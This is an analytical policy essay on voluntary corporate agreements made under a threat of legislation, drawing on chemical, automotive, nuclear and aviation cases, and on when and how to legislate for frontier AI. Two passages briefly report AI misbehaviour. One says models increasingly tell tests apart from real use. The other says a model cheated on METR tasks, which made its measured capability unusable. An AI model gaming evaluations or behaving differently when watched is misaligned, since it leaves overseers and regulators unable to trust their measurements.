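Companies sometimes accept costs that no law imposes on them. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, explain this as a bargain under a legislative threat, meaning a credible signal that law will follow if voluntary action falls short. A regulator offers a polluting company an agreement. If the company refuses, the legislature passes a law with probability *p*, and complying with that law would cost the company *L*. Refusing therefore costs *p* × *L* on average, and the company will accept any agreement whose cost *V* is no higher:

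*V* ≤ *p* × *L*

Suppose the law would cost the company $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing. The company will accept a voluntary cost of up to $40 million. If an election cuts the chance to 10%, the company will accept only $10 million, although the pollution does as much harm as before.

The regulator also has to prefer the agreement to waiting for a law that might not pass. Suppose the law would cut emissions by 50 tonnes at $2 million a tonne, while the company could make cuts for $1.6 million a tonne using its own methods. For simplicity, the regulator cares only about how many tonnes are cut.

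| Chance of a law | Most the company will spend | Cut this pays for | Average cut without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | 6.25 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| 40% | $40 million | 25 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| 80% | $80 million | 50 tonnes | 40 tonnes |

At 40%, any agreement between 20 and 25 tonnes leaves both sides better off, and their bargaining skill determines where in that range they settle. The gain comes from the company's cheaper methods. In an earlier paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli conclude that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is a single company. Even a weak threat therefore produces an agreement, though a small one, so companies' signatures are poor evidence that they will do much.

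The company also has to keep its promise. If keeping it would cost $40 million and breaking it would create only a 10% chance of a law, the company would save money by breaking it. The threat of a law therefore has to continue after the company signs, when politicians are most likely to turn to something else.

Delay alone is worth a lot to a company. Suppose a law that will cost a company $100 million is certain to pass, but a voluntary scheme would postpone it for ten years. At 5% interest, paying $100 million in ten years is equivalent to paying about $61 million now, so the company should be willing to spend up to about $39 million on the scheme.

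Companies can also influence the threat of legislation. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats the probability of legislation as something interest groups compete to influence. In the first example, a company that could lower the chance of a law from 40% to 10% by spending $5 million on lobbying would cut its expected cost from $40 million to $15 million, including the lobbying. It would then offer the regulator a much smaller agreement. A government whose threat is weak can offer rewards instead. One American environmental programme let participants report less often and gave them more flexible permits (Innes and Sam, 2008).

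When an industry has several companies, each would like the others to do the work. Imagine ten companies that would each lose $40 million on average if the industry missed a target that costs $190 million to meet. Five of them could split the cost at $38 million each and come out ahead. If one of the five left, the other four would give up because they would have to pay $47.5 million each, so each has a reason to stay. The other five companies pay nothing. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found the same pattern in a more general model, where some companies still participate despite the free-riders.

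### Discouraging opponents from organising

In Segerson and Miceli's model, the company bargains with a regulator. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) focuses instead on the people who might campaign for a law. Campaigning takes money and time, so a company can prevent a campaign by making it not worth the effort.

Suppose a strict law would be worth $60 million to the people living near a group of factories, and organising to get it would cost them $25 million. They would gain $35 million overall, so they organise. If the factories first make voluntary improvements worth $36 million to the residents, the law would add only $24 million, which is less than the cost of organising. The residents therefore don't campaign, and the factories avoid the further cost of complying with the law.

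The neighbours are slightly better off than if they had fought for the law, because they get $36 million without paying for a campaign. This contradicts critics' usual assumption that forestalling a law must harm the public. But the calculation includes only people who could have organised. People who live further away, or who don't know about the pollution, may lose the protection the law would have given them, and the factories had no reason to offer them anything.

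The model predicts that companies will make larger voluntary improvements where campaigns are cheaper to organise. If a campaign cost $10 million instead of $25 million, the factories would have to offer improvements worth more than $50 million. Maxwell and colleagues tested this prediction on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Releases fell more where membership had increased. The result supports the model, but people who join conservation groups also work for local companies and buy from them, so some of the reduction may have been unrelated to the threat of a law.

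*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds boycotts to a model of this kind. In the model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Activists gain from private pressure on companies when no regulator is active, but this changes when one is, because companies then regulate themselves to avoid public regulation.

### Experiments on public support

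These models assume that voluntary action reduces support for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this assumption in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. They told participants about voluntary environmental programmes and then asked about stricter government rules. The voters considered six issues, including a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink.

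Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This fits the British case, where ministers promised a law after most of the social media companies they invited to talks stayed away.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) suggests that voluntary changes by companies can increase public support for legislation rather than reduce it. In two studies on practices such as cage-free egg production and sustainable forestry, announcements that companies had made such changes sometimes increased support. The effect depended on people's political orientation.

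The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than companies' voluntary practices, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring the same practice companies had adopted. Voluntary action may therefore help a law that copies it and hurt one that goes further. California's governor followed this pattern when he vetoed SB 1047 and signed the milder SB 53.

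Both papers measure what people say soon after reading about a company's actions. Few voters know which codes an industry has signed, so the effect on the general public is probably smaller outside an experiment. The results for officials and activists matter more, because these groups follow voluntary schemes closely and decide whether to start a campaign or introduce a bill.

### Responsible Care

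If a voluntary scheme forestalls a law, the public needs to know whether it works as well as the law would have. The best-studied example is Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

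The association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for emissions. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but a decade after the launch it had expelled none for failing to meet the requirements.

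King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members of the Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that American factories must report to the government. It weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each factory with others of similar size making similar products. The main weakness of this comparison is that companies chose whether to join. A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this.

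| | King and Lenox | Gamper-Rabindran and Finger |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1987–1996 | 1988–2001 |
| Factories | 3,606 | 2,735 |
| Allowance for companies choosing to join | Compared each company or factory with itself over time | Predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other factories |
| Members compared with non-members | Improved more slowly, or no clear difference after that allowance | No reduction in pollution for the number of employees; 7–9% more toxic air pollution in several versions |

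King and Lenox also found that dirtier companies were more likely to be members. They may have joined for help or protection, or they may only have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and without figures for non-members, the association could have credited Responsible Care with the reduction. Few other industries publish the data needed to compare members with non-members, and nobody has a similar control group for the frontier AI commitments.

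The programme may still have had benefits that these studies don't show. The studies measure emissions, but the codes also covered accidents, transport and emergency planning. King and Lenox also suggest that non-members may have improved because Responsible Care drew attention to them.

The programme did more for the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies less after the industry set up the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of once-confidential industry documents that describes the programme as a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

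Responsible Care did not prevent all regulation, though. In November 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act and required plants to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a serious accident might happen and write a plan to prevent one. Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out that the programme had much in common with these requirements. The overlap does not show that the programme prepared the way for the law, because the industry wrote its codes at about the same time as Congress was debating the law, and Bhopal had prompted both. Congress may well have passed much the same requirements without the industry's help.

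### Codes under threat in Europe

Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the effect of a legislative threat on voluntary action. Heritier and Eckert (2008) apply the idea to European industry in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*. In their version, companies regulate themselves when they believe that government will otherwise regulate them.

The makers of PVC, a common plastic, seem to have avoided a general EU law by acting on their voluntary promises. This is a fairly good example of how an agreement should work under the bargaining model. In 2000, while the European Commission was consulting on what to do about PVC's environmental effects, the industry promised, among other things, to recycle an extra 200,000 tonnes a year by 2010. By its own count, it reached about 260,000. The EU never passed a general law on PVC, although in 2023 it restricted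 the use of lead in the plastic under its chemicals legislation.

A credible threat of legislation isn't always enough to produce self-regulation. Meyer describes an attempt to get self-regulation from Europe's intermodal transport industry, which moves goods in containers between ships, trains and lorries. Companies believed the European Commission would legislate, and officials had a good deal of control over the process, but the threat did not have the intended effect. One possible reason is that companies disagreed about which rule they wanted, since a company that expects a law to favour it over its rivals has no reason to regulate itself to prevent that law.

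### The carmakers' pledge of 1998

European carmakers' pledge on carbon dioxide is an unusually clear test because it had a numerical target, a deadline and official yearly figures. In July 1998 their trade association promised to cut the average emissions of new cars sold in the EU to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, down from about 186 grams in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers soon promised the same for 2009. The Commission accepted the pledges in place of legislation and said it would propose a law if the carmakers failed.

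Meeting the target would have required a fall of about 3.5 grams a year. The figures are official averages for new cars from all manufacturers.

| Year | Grams per kilometre | Fall since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 172.2 | |
| 2001 | 169.7 | 2.5 |
| 2002 | 167.2 | 2.5 |
| 2003 | 165.5 | 1.7 |
| 2004 | 163.4 | 2.1 |
| 2005 | 162.4 | 1.0 |
| 2006 | 161.3 | 1.1 |
| 2007 | 158.7 | 2.6 |
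| 2008 | 153.6 | 5.1 |
| 2009 | 145.7 | 7.9 |
| 2010 | 140.3 | 5.4 |

In 2008 the average was almost 14 grams above the target, so the industry had made only about 70% of the promised cut. The Commission had expected this shortfall and announced in February 2007 that it would propose a law. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2009, ten years and nine months after the pledge. It limited the average to 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, with a penalty of up to €95 per car for each gram over the limit.

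The regulation also gave each manufacturer its own target, based on the weight of its cars. The 1998 pledge set only a collective target, which no company could meet alone. A company could therefore keep selling heavier and more powerful cars and hope that others would make up the difference. This is the free-rider problem in Dawson and Segerson's model.

Emissions fell by about 1.8 grams a year between 2000 and 2006, and by about 5.3 grams a year between 2006 and 2010. The threat of legislation probably explains part of the change, but petrol was expensive in 2008, and in 2009 several governments paid people to replace old cars, which mostly increased sales of small cars. The official figures come from laboratory tests, and emissions on the road fell by less because the gap between tests and normal driving widened after the law passed.

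The carmakers' 1998 pledge to cut CO2 emissions probably delayed legislation. The EU had originally wanted new cars to average 120 grams per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest, and did not reach that level until 2015. It is hard to say how long the pledge delayed a law, since countries with large car industries would have resisted one in 1998 too. Germany was still pressing for a slower timetable in 2008.

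But the pledge also prepared the law. From 2000 EU governments had to collect emissions data on every new car, partly to check the pledge. By 2007 officials had years of data on the emissions they wanted to regulate, and carmakers could not argue that the voluntary approach was working.

### Nuclear power and aviation

The best case that voluntary schemes prepare legislation comes from industries where an accident can kill many people. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use accident statistics, case histories and expert assessments to draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power. They argue that industry groups were key to improving safety in both, and make recommendations for similar groups of AI companies, such as the Frontier Model Forum.

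American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects members' plants and can turn to a regulator when a member won't cooperate. By the time King and Lenox wrote, it had twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Responsible Care had no comparable backing from a regulator. King and Lenox also note that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition between them, which made cooperation easier.

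The rules on training nuclear workers in the United States show both delay and preparation. A law signed in January 1983 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to issue regulations or other guidance on training. In 1985 the Commission chose to rely on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' voluntary system for accrediting training programmes. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had required something binding. The Commission issued a regulation in 1993 that largely adopted the industry's approach to training. The voluntary system helped postpone a binding rule for about ten years, but when the rule came, most plants already had programmes that met it.

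American airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s. It aimed to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years and reported a reduction of 83%. The members studied past accidents together and agreed on changes such as better warning systems, some of which regulators had already begun to require, so it is difficult to separate the voluntary group's effect from the law's.

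Aviation and nuclear power already had regulators that could ground an aircraft or close a reactor. Their experience is good evidence that voluntary groups can improve on binding rules, but much weaker evidence that such groups will lead to binding rules where none exist. No federal regulator could shut down a member of an American AI industry association for ignoring the association's advice.

### When each claim holds

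A voluntary scheme is most likely to delay a law that has a realistic chance of passing. The carmakers faced such a law, but the American AI companies in 2026 mostly did not. Delay is also more likely when nearly every company joins, because there are no obvious holdouts to blame, and it tends to last longer when outsiders can't measure the results. The carmakers had to publish a figure that showed they were falling behind, whereas in the first decade of Responsible Care an outsider needed a statistical study to learn much the same about its members.

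Whether a voluntary scheme prepares the way for legislation depends more on whether someone keeps a usable record than on whether the companies are sincere. British officials could turn their device security code into law because they had written it with that in mind. Younger's principles for personal data also largely became law, but nobody had measured how companies applied them, so Parliament learned little from twelve years of voluntary practice.

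Voluntary schemes also prepare legislators for some laws better than others. Companies choose which measures to try and pick ones they can afford, so legislators learn a lot about cheap measures and very little about expensive ones, such as holding more capital or withholding a product from sale. Even when legislators learn from a scheme, they may lack the votes to pass a law. Voluntary oversight of derivatives dealers, for example, was followed by an Act in 2000 that took powers away from regulators.

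Case studies probably make voluntary schemes look as if they prepare legislation more often than they do. When legislators borrow from a voluntary code, anyone can compare the two texts, but when nobody introduces a bill because a code already exists, there is usually no trace of it.

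## When to legislate on frontier AI

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its direction but don't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge's remark that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but adds that he did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He wanted governments to act early and adjust as evidence came in.

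*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) mentions two ways to deal with this problem: keep the rules flexible, or try to predict the futures a technology might bring. Prediction has a poor record in the cases above. Younger's committee thought private companies' computers were not yet a threat to privacy, and the scientists at Asilomar feared a laboratory strain that turned out to be harmless.

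Recent reports on AI policy describe a related problem, the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Bad laws, like the technologies that concerned Collingridge, can become hard to change.

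Waiting to legislate helps only if better evidence arrives, and for AI it may not. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Companies also hold much of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research group METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

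### How much AI changes during a legislative delay

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures task length by estimating how long skilled people need for each task, and most of the tasks are in software. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which used METR's data as of October 2026, estimates that the time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

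Dividing a legislative delay by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that would happen before a law applied:

doublings = days from proposal to first duties ÷ doubling time in days

The delay here starts when lawmakers propose a rule or promise a law, and it includes the commencement lag. It excludes the earlier years when nobody was planning a rule, because they are irrelevant to a government deciding now. The table also uses two other doubling times from METR (2026), 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for 2019 to 2025.

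| | Fast: EU rules for general-purpose AI | Slow: Britain's Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal or promise | June 2023 | May 2018 |
| First duties | August 2025 | March 2025 |
| Delay | About 790 days | About 2,490 days |
| Doublings at 129 days | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| Doublings at 89 days | 8.9 | 28.0 |
| Doublings at 196 days | 4.0 | 12.7 |

Six doublings would multiply the time horizon by about 70. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of roughly 17 hours in April 2026. If the trend continued, a law proposed that month and passed on the EU's timetable would first apply to models with a horizon of about 1,200 hours, or seven months of full-time work. Nineteen doublings would multiply the horizon by more than 600,000, which is too large to be a meaningful forecast.

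A law that names particular tests or thresholds could therefore be badly out of date before it took effect, even on the fast timetable. A duty to report serious incidents would stay useful for much longer.

### What the doublings don't show

A more capable model doesn't necessarily cause more harm. A model that can complete longer programming tasks may help a criminal break into a computer, but it may also help the owner find the flaw first. Harm also depends on who can use the model, how well the developer contains it and how prepared everyone else is, and nobody has estimated a doubling time for harm.

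The time horizon is also a narrow measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people it times start with little knowledge of the project. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

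*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would trail the benchmark by five doublings, or about 21 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so capability at real work may be doubling more slowly than the table assumes.

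Statisticians have also questioned whether each doubling is equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The doubling time, however, seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The number of doublings during a delay is therefore more reliable than the prediction of seven months' work.

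### Start with transparency and incident reporting

One proposal is to legislate now, mainly to gather evidence. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53, California's frontier AI law, on these grounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence.

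This proposal suits the evidence dilemma because lawmakers can adopt it before they know much about which safeguards work. It could also give a regulator information that developers do not disclose voluntarily. Anthropic said its redactions protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable reason to withhold evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator bound by confidentiality.

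But nobody has to act on the evidence. The FTC's website surveys gave Congress good data in 2000, but Congress passed no general privacy law. A transparency law might make stricter rules less likely by satisfying public demand for some kind of law. Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be the final law on frontier AI. Legislators could reduce the risk of inaction by naming an official who must report by a fixed date on whether the evidence justifies stricter rules.

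### Pass the powers before anyone needs them

An enabling power lets a minister or agency make binding rules later without a new act. A legislature could grant one for frontier AI now and state the conditions for using it. The conditions might be a serious incident of a defined kind, a developer's refusal to allow testing, or a test result above a set level.

Most of the benefit is speed. British ministers plan to enforce their social media ban for under-16s less than a year after announcing it. That is fewer than three doublings, compared with 19 for the original Online Safety Act. The emergency directive on American pipelines took 20 days, about a sixth of a doubling.

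Preset conditions work only if regulators can reliably measure whether they have been met. Suppose a law let a regulator order outside tests of any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust. The regulator could not have said whether the condition was met, and the company would presumably have argued for 11 hours. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded that the capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

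An incident is easier to verify, but by then someone may already have been harmed. A law could list several conditions, any one of which would be enough. It would also need some safeguard against officials failing to act, since American officials held their emergency power for years without using it for pipeline cybersecurity. Britain set conditions for AI legislation in 2024 but created no power to use once they were met.

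### Put principles into law and add rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends first requiring developers to follow broad principles. A principle might be that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require a particular test for dangerous abilities. Rules are clearer and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to meet the wording of a requirement rather than its purpose.

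Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to follow the principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how they comply, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The law would probably become more specific over time, and some requirements could be rules from the start. They state seven assumptions and accept that anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules sooner.

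| Assumption in 2024 | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and changing quickly | Still true |
| Many safety practices are new | Less true, since a dozen companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Plausible, because they hold most of the data |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Better supported, because competition has weakened some promises |
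| Regulators have limited expertise and information | True in most places; Britain's institute has expertise but no right of access |
| Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested for AI |
| Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty | Probably, though Meta cited legal uncertainty when it refused to sign the EU's code |

The assumptions about regulators are somewhat in tension, because an agency that doesn't know enough to write a rule may not know enough to recognise a bad safety plan. A company can also defend almost any plan under a principle such as "safe and secure". Judging a plan is usually easier than writing one, so the proposal can still work, but only if the agency has expert staff from the start.

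The promised rules may also never arrive, as happened with the 50 data protection codes that Lindop's committee proposed. A deadline for the first rules would help. So would writing rules immediately where practice has settled, as it largely has for how soon to report an incident.

### Keep soft law for good

Adam Thierer defends soft law in American technology policy and thinks governments should keep relying on it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) also opposes new statutes for particular technologies, but mainly wants courts to apply general law on fraud, negligence and contracts. He is wary of some soft law because agencies that govern through guidance and informal enforcement are less accountable than those that make formal rules.

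Dickinson argues that new technologies repeatedly cause wonder, then fear, then legislation, with examples from the printing press to video games. In this view, legislators can't know enough about a changing technology to write good rules, big companies influence the rules they do write, and revising those rules is slow. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) makes a milder version of the argument, noting that AI mostly speeds up activities that existing jurisdictions cover and that early computing laws sometimes overreached.

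The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, one of Dickinson's case studies, made it a crime to exceed "authorized access" to a computer. Prosecutors sometimes used it against people who had only broken a website's terms of use, and the Supreme Court did not narrow the phrase until 2021.

General law deals poorly with very large harms. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so fear of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful. Courts also act mostly after the harm, and only if someone can show who caused it. Permanent soft law therefore makes most sense for AI harms that are limited and easy to trace. Thierer's warning against comparing soft law with an ideal statute also partly applies here, because Congress may not pass any statute.

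### Supervised self-regulation

American securities markets use a system that falls between a voluntary code and direct regulation. The SEC has supervised industry-run regulators since 1934. The largest is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which every brokerage firm must join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its more than 3,000 members and can fine or expel them. Minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need the SEC's approval first.

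Thomas (2026) proposes the same for frontier AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Congress would create a supervising agency and require leading developers to join an industry body, probably the existing Frontier Model Forum. If a model scored above a set level on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons, its developer would have to pass further tests before release. The industry body could suspend a model released without passing those tests, and the agency could step in if the body failed to act.

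The main advantage of an industry-funded body is compulsory membership. Thomas reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw no sense in binding itself while competitors raced ahead. Rules that applied to every developer would remove that reason, and a statute could let rivals agree on safety standards without breaking competition law. Industry fees would also pay for staff a government agency could not afford.

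But the body might have only about a dozen members, each with a seat on its board, and they could write rules to suit themselves. Thomas answers that independent directors and the agency would restrain them, that outsiders can watch a dozen companies more easily than 3,000, and that compliance costs hardly matter when a model costs billions to train. The last answer is incomplete because members could write tests that favour their own methods without making compliance expensive. FINRA also failed to stop Bernard Madoff's fraud despite the SEC's supervision. The scheme would not avoid the initial delay either, because Congress would still have to pass a law and build an agency.

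### How frontier AI differs from the earlier technologies

The small number of frontier AI developers is a reason to legislate earlier. Britain's data protection register had to cover tens of thousands of computer users or more, whereas a frontier AI regulator could know every company it supervised. Small groups can also reach voluntary agreements more easily, as derivatives dealers did on unconfirmed trades, but those dealers already had regulators.

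Fast change in frontier AI makes a late start more harmful, which favours legislating early for powers and reporting duties. But it also makes detailed technical rules go out of date, which favours writing those later.

Irreversible harm is the clearest reason to act early. Suppose a rule would cost companies $1 billion a year and would prevent an accident costing $100 billion. Passing it a year sooner is worthwhile if the chance of the accident in that year is above 1%. If people could repair 90% of the damage afterwards, the chance would have to be above 10%. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares early action on AI with closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone has full information and may achieve little later. This argument holds only if the early rule would prevent the harm, and legislators don't know whether it would. It supports rules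 against releasing model weights, which nobody can recall, more strongly than rules on chatbots, which a company can withdraw.

Thomas notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly called for regulation. Such requests suggest that a law will come earlier, because they make it politically easier to pass, but that it will probably be mild. American scientists asked for national rules on genetic engineering in 1977, then fought the bill that included penalties. A company's support for a specific bill, including the parts that would burden the company, is much better evidence than a general request.

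### Laws made after a shock

If legislators wait, an accident may force them to act. Dickinson expects laws written in a panic to overreach, and the pipeline case partly supports this, since officials had to replace most of their hurried technical measures within a year. But a calm legislature can write a weak law, as the American drug bills before the 1937 poisonings showed.

The danger of a badly made law is therefore a reason to prepare one early, even if a government doesn't want to pass it yet. Officials could publish a draft bill, consult on it and test its definitions against real incidents before an emergency. They would have to keep revising it, because a draft left unchanged for a year would be nearly three doublings out of date.
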